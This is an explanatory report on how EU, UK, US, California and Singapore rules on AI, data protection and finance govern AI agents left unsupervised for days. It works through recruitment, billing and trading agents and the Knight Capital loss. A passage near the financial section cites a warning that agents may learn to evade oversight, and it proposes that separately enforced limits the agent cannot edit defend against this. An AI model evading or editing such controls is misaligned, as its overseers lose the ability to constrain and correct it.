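The retailer would be wise to hold the rejections until Monday evening, whatever the regulator thinks about monitoring. Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able to override or reverse the agent's output, and a rejection is much easier to reverse before the applicant has read it and taken another job. If the provider's instructions call for sign-off, a recruiter who spends a minute on each rejection needs about 31 hours, which costs $1,850. The agent can work for three days whether or not sign-off is required.

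Suppose the retailer also starts a coding agent at the same time, to rewrite its stock-control software. The agent writes, tests and debugs code and installs it on a trial server, and nobody checks on it until Monday. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply, because writing stock-control software isn't an Annex III use and the software isn't a safety component. In a table of common agent types, Nannini and colleagues link coding agents to the Act's transparency rules, and also to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, if the code ends up in such a product. The retailer also has to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty covers every AI system, though the 2026 amendment softened it. None of these rules requires anyone to watch the agent. The same is true of the billing agent from the earlier sections, because correcting a charge isn't a decision about anyone's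 creditworthiness.

There are exceptions to "normally not high-risk." Under the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the draft guidelines, the test is whether an AI system directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure. An agent that maintains or runs the software protecting a power grid from physical damage might meet that test, but one that writes the power company's invoicing software doesn't.

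The Act's oversight duties therefore apply to agents that make or shape decisions about people, but not to most software work. Agents can already complete their longest tasks in software, so the duties mostly do not apply to the runs that companies have most reason to want.

### The 2026 delay and the systems that may escape

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which mostly stand alone, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For machinery, the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery regulation itself, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

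So in December 2026 a company can legally run the recruitment agent for three days without meeting Article 14 or Article 26. Any company that is holding back such runs now because of the Act is either preparing for duties that are a year away or has misunderstood the timetable.

Some systems may never have to comply. Under Article 111(2) of the amended Act, the regulation applies to high-risk systems already on the market on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A provider could first sell a recruitment agent in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2031 without ever building the stop button. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the provider's customers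 would be exempt from Article 26 as well. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

The objection is serious for simple screening tools, which can stay useful for years with little change. It is weaker for agents that run for days, because their providers keep replacing the underlying model. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reports, an agent left unchanged for a year would have about a tenth of the horizon of a new one. Few providers would accept that to avoid building a stop button. The text doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change of design. If regulators decide that it doesn't, a provider could keep the exemption while improving the agent.

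### Standards and guidance

The Act mostly leaves it to harmonised standards to define how much oversight is enough. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

The relevant standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and hadn't reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight when an agent takes many steps by itself. The Future Society, a nonprofit, concluded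 in a report that the standards would probably not fully address agents' risks.

The Commission has given little guidance on overseeing AI agents. As of early 2026, its AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, and its help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 discuss agents but cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines on compliance will follow, and the amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no date. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies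 that assess high-risk systems, where it is listed under emerging technologies.

### Can agents comply at all?

Scholars disagree about whether the oversight rule will be workable once the delay ends. Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem lies in the design of the Act. They argue that it treats an AI system as a product with well-defined boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and a clear division of responsibility between companies, and that agents fit none of these assumptions well. They also find the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. On this view, Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve over an agent, because the more closely a person follows its steps, the less reason there is to use it.

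In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose resolving this conflict by moving most of the human work to before and after the run. They agree that nobody can usefully review a stream of small actions one at a time, and that checking only the overall pattern finds some harms too late. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. The leader writes down rules, values and limits in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works alone within them. Afterwards the leader reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and corrects the rules for the next round.

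For the retailer, this might mean that a recruiter spends Friday afternoon writing rules for the agent. It must not use age or photographs, must leave every applicant close to the cut-off for a person to decide, and must pause and call the recruiter if it starts rejecting women much more often than men. On Monday, the recruiter would read a sample of the decisions before the rejections go out.

Baum and colleagues consider this arguably in line with Article 14. The difficulty is that the Article requires oversight while the system is in use, and writing rules on Friday looks like preparation. They answer that each run has its own cycle of specification, action and inspection, and that all three belong to the period of use. They also keep live intervention for situations specified in the rules, so the stop button remains. Together with the Article's words "as appropriate and proportionate",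 this makes a decent legal case. In practice, however, the agent only calls for help in situations somebody foresaw. If it begins to mark down applicants with career gaps, and no rule covers gaps, the recruiter gets no alert all weekend. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that such a scheme creates an illusion of control.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in operation, for example as it accumulates memories and adjusts to feedback. The Act allows for changes that the provider anticipated and assessed, but an unforeseen change that affects compliance can amount to a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment. A provider that can't trace the changes can't tell which kind has occurred,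 so it can't show that the agent still matches the one that passed the assessment.

Long runs make this worse. After two days of reading CVs, the recruitment agent may have built up notes on what a good applicant looks like, and may judge the 1,900th applicant by a different standard from the 10th. But the conclusion applies only to drift that nobody can trace. A provider could keep the same model version throughout, clear the agent's memory between runs, log every note it makes and have it rescore a few of the first applicants at the end. Matching scores would be some evidence that the standard held. If the scores differ, the recruiter can find the notes that changed the standard and discard the affected decisions before any applicant hears about them.

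## Data-protection limits on decisions made without a person

The AI Act's oversight duties don't start until December 2027, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already limits what the retailer's recruitment agent can do. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The retailer must comply because it is the controller, meaning that it decides why and how to use the personal data. The rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act, or uses AI at all. Fines for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

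Article 22 in effect requires a person to approve the decisions it covers before they take effect, unless one of three exceptions applies. Under an exception, a decision can usually take effect without a person's approval, but a person must be available afterwards to anyone who objects.

### Which decisions count

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

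A legal effect changes somebody's rights or duties, as when a company cancels a contract. The GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) give examples of similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

Very little of what the billing agent does over the weekend meets these conditions. Its five thousand edits and tests aren't decisions about anyone. Refunding an overcharge probably doesn't count either, since it only returns money the customer didn't owe under the contract. If the agent also closed the accounts of customers it flagged for suspected fraud, it would be ending contracts, and Article 22 would apply.

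### How a score can be the decision

The 2023 case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

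The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. On those facts, SCHUFA's scoring counted as an automated decision even though a bank refused the loan.

The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ the detailed explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, even though it would know how the score was produced. The bank might have to give that explanation but generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

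That argument is weaker when a company uses its own agent, because the same company holds the ranking and sends the rejections. A court would more likely ask directly whether the recruiter played a real part in each rejection. SCHUFA fits better if the agent buys a score from another firm, such as a rating of how likely each applicant is to quit within a year. If the retailer rejects nearly everyone with a bad rating, the rating firm is making automated decisions and needs its own exception.

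### What a person has to do

Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities finished in 2018, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the person approving it routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

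A recruiter who spends two seconds confirming each of the agent's 1,850 rejections needs about an hour, which costs $62 at the $60 hourly rate used so far. Spending three minutes on each, enough to read the application, takes 92.5 hours and costs $5,550. One minute is enough to read the agent's summary but not much of the CV. No rule sets a minimum time, and obvious cases, such as an applicant for a driving job who has no licence, need less, but the retailer would have trouble defending two seconds per application.

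The recruiter's rate of agreement with the agent can't alone establish whether the recruiter reviews its decisions carefully. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, careful and careless recruiters will both confirm about 99 of every 100 decisions. Better evidence would be logs of the recruiter opening the applications, a record of reversals with reasons, or the recruiter's response to planted errors of the kind Yin and colleagues proposed for a different purpose.

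Article 22 also applies to each decision separately. If a recruiter reads 100 of the 1,850 rejections, the other 1,750 are still solely automated. Baum and colleagues propose writing rules before a run and inspecting the results afterwards. Even if this satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, it doesn't involve a person in each decision. Writing the rules carefully doesn't change this, because people also write the rules behind automatic credit refusals, which are the GDPR's example of a solely automated decision.

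### The three exceptions

A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects laws that authorise automated decisions to provide the same rights. Sensitive data, such as the information about health or union membership that CVs often contain, can be used in the decision only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

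None of the exceptions fits the retailer well. No law authorises automated hiring for shops in general. Consent must be freely given, and it isn't if applicants expect that refusing it will end their chances. To rely on consent, the retailer would have to offer a route where a recruiter reads the application.

The contract exception is the most promising because the retailer wants to sign contracts with 50 of the applicants. Under the 2018 guidelines, automatic sifting may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. But this retailer has 2,000, and having people read them all would cost $6,000, or $120 per job, which a regulator could reasonably say the retailer can afford.

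If an exception did apply, people would have less work to do and could do it after the run. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond to a request. If 74 of the rejected applicants (4%) asked for a person to review their case, and each review took 15 minutes, the work would take 18.5 hours and cost $1,110, and none of it would have to happen at the weekend.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the retailer gives the agent a wider job. At 6 p.m. on Friday, the agent starts repairing software that has been losing attachments when it imports applications from the company's website. By noon on Saturday, it has read all 2,000 applications and picked 400 people for a chat interview. By 6 p.m. on Monday, it has finished the interviews, booked 150 of the candidates to meet a recruiter, and written rejections for everyone else.

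| Step | Does Article 22 require a person? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and test the import software | No | |
| Convert CVs to a common format | No | |
| Choose 400 applicants for chat interviews | Yes, unless an exception applies | Before the other 1,600 lose their chance |
| Book 150 meetings with recruiters | Probably not, as an invitation costs the applicant little | |
| Send 1,850 rejections | Yes, unless an exception applies | Before sending |
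| Reconsider a rejection sent under the contract or consent exception | Yes | Afterwards, if the applicant asks |

The rejections can wait in a queue until a recruiter has dealt with them, like the billing agent's refunds. The choice of 400 interviewees is harder to delay, because the rest of the weekend's work depends on it. Reading the other 1,600 applications at three minutes each would take 80 hours, which is far more than a recruiter could do on a Saturday afternoon.

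If the agent carried on with its 400 and left the rest for a recruiter to reconsider on Monday, the recruiter would be comparing people who have had an interview with people who haven't, and would probably follow the agent's first cut almost every time. That looks a lot like drawing strongly on a score. A safer plan is to have the agent interview all 2,000 applicants. This uses more computing but no recruiter time, and the agent rules nobody out before a person has looked at their application.

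With that change, the agent can work alone for all 72 hours, but complying with Article 22 removes most of the saving. Reading the 1,850 applications that the agent wants to reject costs only $450 less than reading all 2,000. The retailer still gets the interviews and the repaired software, but it has little reason to start the run if it mainly wanted to avoid reading CVs.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

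The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament tracks on its page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The part that delayed the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the data-protection part has not.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions only in the three excepted cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two wordings logically allow the same decisions, but the objection has some basis, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permissions more broadly.

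The more important change for agents is to the contract exception, which would apply even if a person could have made the decision. A regulator could no longer defeat the retailer's case just by pointing out that recruiters could read the applications themselves. The retailer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and give rejected applicants access to a person.

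National governments, which negotiate through the Council, have partly returned to the earlier approach. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, again words the rule as a right. EDRi had already welcomed signs of this in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the June draft's recitals still state that a company may automate a decision that a human could take.

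The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which no longer looks possible. The present Article 22 will therefore probably still apply to runs planned for the first months of 2027.

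### The UK and California

The UK has already loosened its rules further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Companies can now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A restriction close to the old prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

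A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, according to the text of the law on the *Article 22A* page of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recruiter who just clicks through the list would probably not count as meaningful involvement, as in the EU, but the consequences are milder in the UK. The retailer would owe its UK applicants the safeguards, but it could send the rejections on Monday evening without anyone reading them, as long as the agent had ignored things like health information in the CVs.

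California's privacy regulator completed its own rules in September 2025, and companies that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care that a tool makes without human involvement. They define involvement much as the EU guidelines do. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

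A company without such a person must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone able to overturn the decision. Hiring tools are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended, don't unlawfully discriminate and only assess whether an applicant can do the job. A retailer that qualified for neither exemption would need a recruiter to decide on the applications of everyone who opted out, while the agent worked through the rest.

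## Financial rules on supervising automated systems

Banks and brokers have let software act without individual approval for decades. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a recruiter needs to open one application, and nobody expects a person to confirm each of them. Financial regulators mostly require firms to keep such systems under control, and they hold firms and managers responsible for the results. In 2026 regulators in the US, the UK and Singapore published a good deal about AI agents, but most of it consists of suggestions. (The EU has gone further for consumer credit scoring, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use.)

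### What FINRA requires of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for brokers in the United States. Its Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to their business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

A broker can break Rule 3110 if nobody has worked out how to supervise its agent, even if the agent never makes a bad trade. A bad trade alone doesn't break the rule. The rule also requires a qualified supervisor to review the firm's transactions, but the review can happen afterwards and focus on the riskiest ones.

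The report lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk but does not forbid it. It says firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory problems. Its suggested considerations include where to put a human in the loop, how to track what an agent does and how to restrict it. A broker could consider these points and decide that a certain kind of action needs no approval, but it would still have to defend that decision as reasonable if FINRA asked.

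In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, describes six types of AI agents that brokers have begun to explore, including agents that write software and agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. Ruppert adds that these observations create no new requirements.

Some older FINRA rules require human approval at specific points. FINRA has long required a qualified supervisor to approve most promotional or advisory material for more than 25 retail investors before a firm uses it. If an agent drafts a letter on Saturday recommending a cheaper fund to 3,000 clients, the firm can't send it until the supervisor approves it. But one approval covers all 3,000 copies, and a firm that expects to need the letter can have the wording approved on Friday.

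Another long-standing rule covers brokers who trade a customer's account at their own discretion. The firm must approve each of these orders promptly in writing. The approval comes after the order, so it doesn't delay the trade, but somebody has to be at work to give it.

### Why trading programs don't wait for approval

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers' programs send orders straight to the exchanges under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to check every order automatically before it gets there. The broker's system must block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look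 like accidental duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, so that customers can't raise their own limits, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Suppose a broker lets an agent trade the firm's own money from Monday to Wednesday, and the agent sends 12,000 orders. Approval by a person, at two minutes an order and $60 an hour, would take 400 hours and cost $24,000. Prices would also move before most approvals arrived. An automatic cap on the size of each order costs almost nothing to apply.

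The cap lowers *L* in the earlier inequality, where a review is worth its cost if c < p · d · L. If one order in a thousand is harmful and the cap limits the loss from a bad order to $1,000, a review that catches half of the bad orders saves an average of 50 cents per order. A $5 review would cost more than it saves, which is why the cap can replace the sign-off.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's settlement order of October 2013 sets out what happened. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before. Customers' orders that morning set off the old function, which kept sending orders because it didn't register that the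 market had already filled them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight had people on the loop who could watch the firm's positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen produced no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alarms. When staff did respond, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

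A hard limit would have worked much better. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At that average pace, the account would have passed $2 million within the first second.

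The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. It faulted the firm for weak automatic controls and poor procedures for installing code. Knight did not have a second technician check the installation, and one might well have found the eighth server. A person could therefore have prevented the loss by checking the software at release, not by checking the orders. Likewise, for the billing agent from the earlier sections, spending half an hour on the corrected program before its release probably protects the company more than spending two minutes on each of 312 refunds.

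### How far the trading precedent carries

The EU requires more human attention than the US does. Under its rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, an investment firm must monitor its trading algorithms in real time during the hours when they send orders to a trading venue. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control function must do this. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. This control rule limits unsupervised runs more directly than most approval rules do. An EU firm can't leave an agent trading overnight with nobody watching, but it can let the same agent research trading strategies from Friday to Monday, because the monitoring duty applies only when orders are going out.

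Limits also work better for some actions than for others. A refund has an amount and a destination, so the billing company could cap each refund at what the customer paid, allow one per customer, permit payments only to the original card and set a total for the weekend. With those four limits, the agent could probably send the money without involving the manager. The 312 emails are harder to limit because a program can count them and check the addresses, but no numerical limit catches a sentence that wrongly admits fraud.

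Limits can also miss slow losses. Suppose the broker's agent may never hold more than $1 million of shares, and it loses $50 on average each time it buys and sells. After 6,000 such pairs of trades, the broker has lost $300,000 without the agent coming near its limit. A cap on total losses would catch this if the broker had set one.

The limits must also be outside the agent's control. The SEC required brokers to control the limits because customers had an interest in loose ones. Nannini and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade oversight, which suggests that a separate program should likewise enforce an agent's limits, and that the agent shouldn't have permission to edit that program.

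### US bank supervisors and their unenforceable guidance

Banks have no rule for agents equivalent to the market access rule. Their main federal supervisors are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In April 2026 these agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank acts on a calculation that is wrong or misused. The new text is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

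OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The guidance therefore doesn't prohibit a bank from running an agent for three days, but it also gives the bank no clear rule to rely on, and supervisors can still act against practices they consider unsafe.

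The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents. It isn't clear whether they have. In November the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order, and the framework uses it for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with expected progress in AI.

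The framework suggests that a bank could apply stricter controls to agents whose failure could have greater consequences. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple agent that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This fits the view of Nannini and colleagues that an agent's external actions matter more than its design.

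*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the framework's section on human oversight. The firm says the framework uses human-in-the-loop in the usual sense, while human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. How much of either a bank needs may depend on the consequences of the agent's actions, how autonomous the agent is, whether the bank can reverse its actions and how many it takes. The firm doesn't list running time as a factor, though an agent left alone for three days would be highly autonomous.

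An on-call engineer who is asleep doesn't clearly count as active monitoring under this definition, so a bank whose agent runs unwatched all weekend probably has no human in the loop or on the loop. This matters little for work in a test copy of a program, because the consequences are small. For payments, an examiner would want to know what replaces the person, and hard limits would be a decent answer.

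Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks, and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster still thinks banks can learn from it what examiners may look at. A bank with an examination coming up seems very unlikely to ignore it.

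Bank supervisors are also asking more questions about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they had begun to ask about it in routine examinations. By October they were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

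State attorneys general want binding law and have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their appeal with the actions of federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. For now, federal model-risk guidance does not require a bank to have a person approve its agent's actions, though doing so may be a sensible way to avoid an awkward conversation with an examiner.

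### Personal responsibility in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has ruled out separate AI regulations and relies on its existing rules, which set outcomes and leave the method to firms. The two that matter most for agents are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

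This is a responsibility rule, and it probably influences managers more than an ordinary threat of damages. A company can treat an occasional loss as a cost of doing business, but a manager whose career is at risk may want a human reviewer even when the review costs the company more than it saves.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which Sheldon Mills wrote for the FCA's board, examines how the regime will cope with AI. Published in July, it arranges the use of AI along five human roles. The examples below come mostly from a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer.

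| Human role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Summarises the terms of an account |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings accounts as the person refines the criteria |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Draws up a plan for switching accounts |
| Approver | Prepares an action, and the person authorises it | Prepares a transfer for approval |
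| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors outcomes | Makes transfers and logs them for later review |

The approver is a human in the loop. The observer's role is less well defined, because monitoring outcomes could mean watching a screen all day or reading a log on Monday morning. The agent runs unsupervised for days only in the second case, so a firm could reach the end of Mills's scale without allowing such a run.

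Mills found that UK retail firms mostly keep people in the loop today but are already testing more autonomous uses of AI, and that many could be using much more autonomous systems by 2030. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit current rules or public attitudes, although one in five UK adults is already open to AI making financial decisions for them.

No firm that took part in the Mills Review asked for changes to the Senior Managers Regime, but firms wanted to know how to comply with it as they automate more. In a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), Mills warns that "evidencing accountability may become more complex" as systems move towards the approver and observer roles. Firms and individuals stay accountable even for changes in a model's behaviour that they don't directly control.

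Suppose a UK bank lets an agent send 312 refunds over a weekend, and 40 go to the wrong accounts. If the head of payments had a clerk approve each refund, the bank can show the regulator who approved each one and when. If the agent worked alone, the head of payments has to show how the bank tested it, who set its limits, why those limits were reasonable, what would have triggered an alarm and who would have responded. This evidence takes more work to assemble, and there is little precedent for how much is enough.

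That gives managers a reason to prefer sign-off even where limits protect customers better. As with the recruiter's rejections, a list of approvals may be very weak evidence of how carefully anyone read what they approved. Firms will keep producing these lists if the FCA accepts them as reasonable steps, but sign-off loses most of its advantage for managers if the FCA asks what the clerk looked at.

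On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for firms, technology providers and social media platforms, following a joint statement with other UK regulators on personal AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) took the main message to be that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) explains that these obligations also cover systems the firm bought from someone else. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Approval records alone don't show that understanding, and in Albu's account the FCA doesn't ask for approval of each action.

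The FCA wants firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. An agent may have its owner's permission to buy cloud storage at 3 a.m. on Sunday, but the seller's bank may still want a person to confirm the payment. The run would then stop, and the owner couldn't fix that by improving the agent.

The FCA's guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), gives examples of good practice and draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and tests in its AI Lab. The FCA first published it in October and updated it on 1 December. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples aren't rules, but a manager who had followed them would find it easier to prove they took reasonable steps. Like the clear rule discussed earlier, the examples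 could help a cautious company drop a reviewer it kept only out of uncertainty.

Mills was more cautious about the FCA's own AI. According to Slaughter and May, the review recommends developing it only to the consultant and approver levels, so that human supervisors stay responsible for key decisions.

### Automatic checkpoints in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers must provide effective oversight, with clear accountability and a stated level of acceptable risk. Institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions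 remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) do not apply yet. The parts on oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027. The controls over an AI system's life cycle start on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains that, in the November 2025 draft, these controls included human oversight in proportion to the risk. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

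A white paper that MAS and a group of companies published in July proposes a framework for running AI agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS starts from the premise that agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Under SAFR, a checkpoint verifies that each action an agent proposes is within its mandate and risk limits, and records the result before the action is carried out. The framework also defines when a person steps in, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

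This is very close to the market access rule, extended from share orders to other financial tasks. Companies have tested it in payments, treasury work, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice. It should work best for payments, because a checkpoint can compare a payment with a limit. Checking whether investment advice suits a client takes judgment, which another AI system or a person would have to supply.

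Checkpoints offer no protection if an agent can bypass them. In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts. An agent that logs in as the customer can do whatever the customer can do, and the bank can't tell the two apart. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check an agent's identity and authority. A customer could then authorise payments of up to $200 to known suppliers for a week, and the bank could enforce those limits.

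### Agents that trade for retail customers

The sharpest dispute of 2026 concerns agents that trade for ordinary investors. In May, Robinhood, a US brokerage with about 29 million customers, released a tool that lets technically skilled users connect their own agents to its trading platform. By late July, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee had asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about investor protection, brokers' duties, market integrity and the accountability of AI developers. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) links the questions to Robinhood's tools.

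Robinhood nevertheless began offering all its customers ready-made agents at the end of September, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers give instructions in plain English. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, these instructions range from buying $200 of a company's shares to setting up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, or that looks for opportunities all night.

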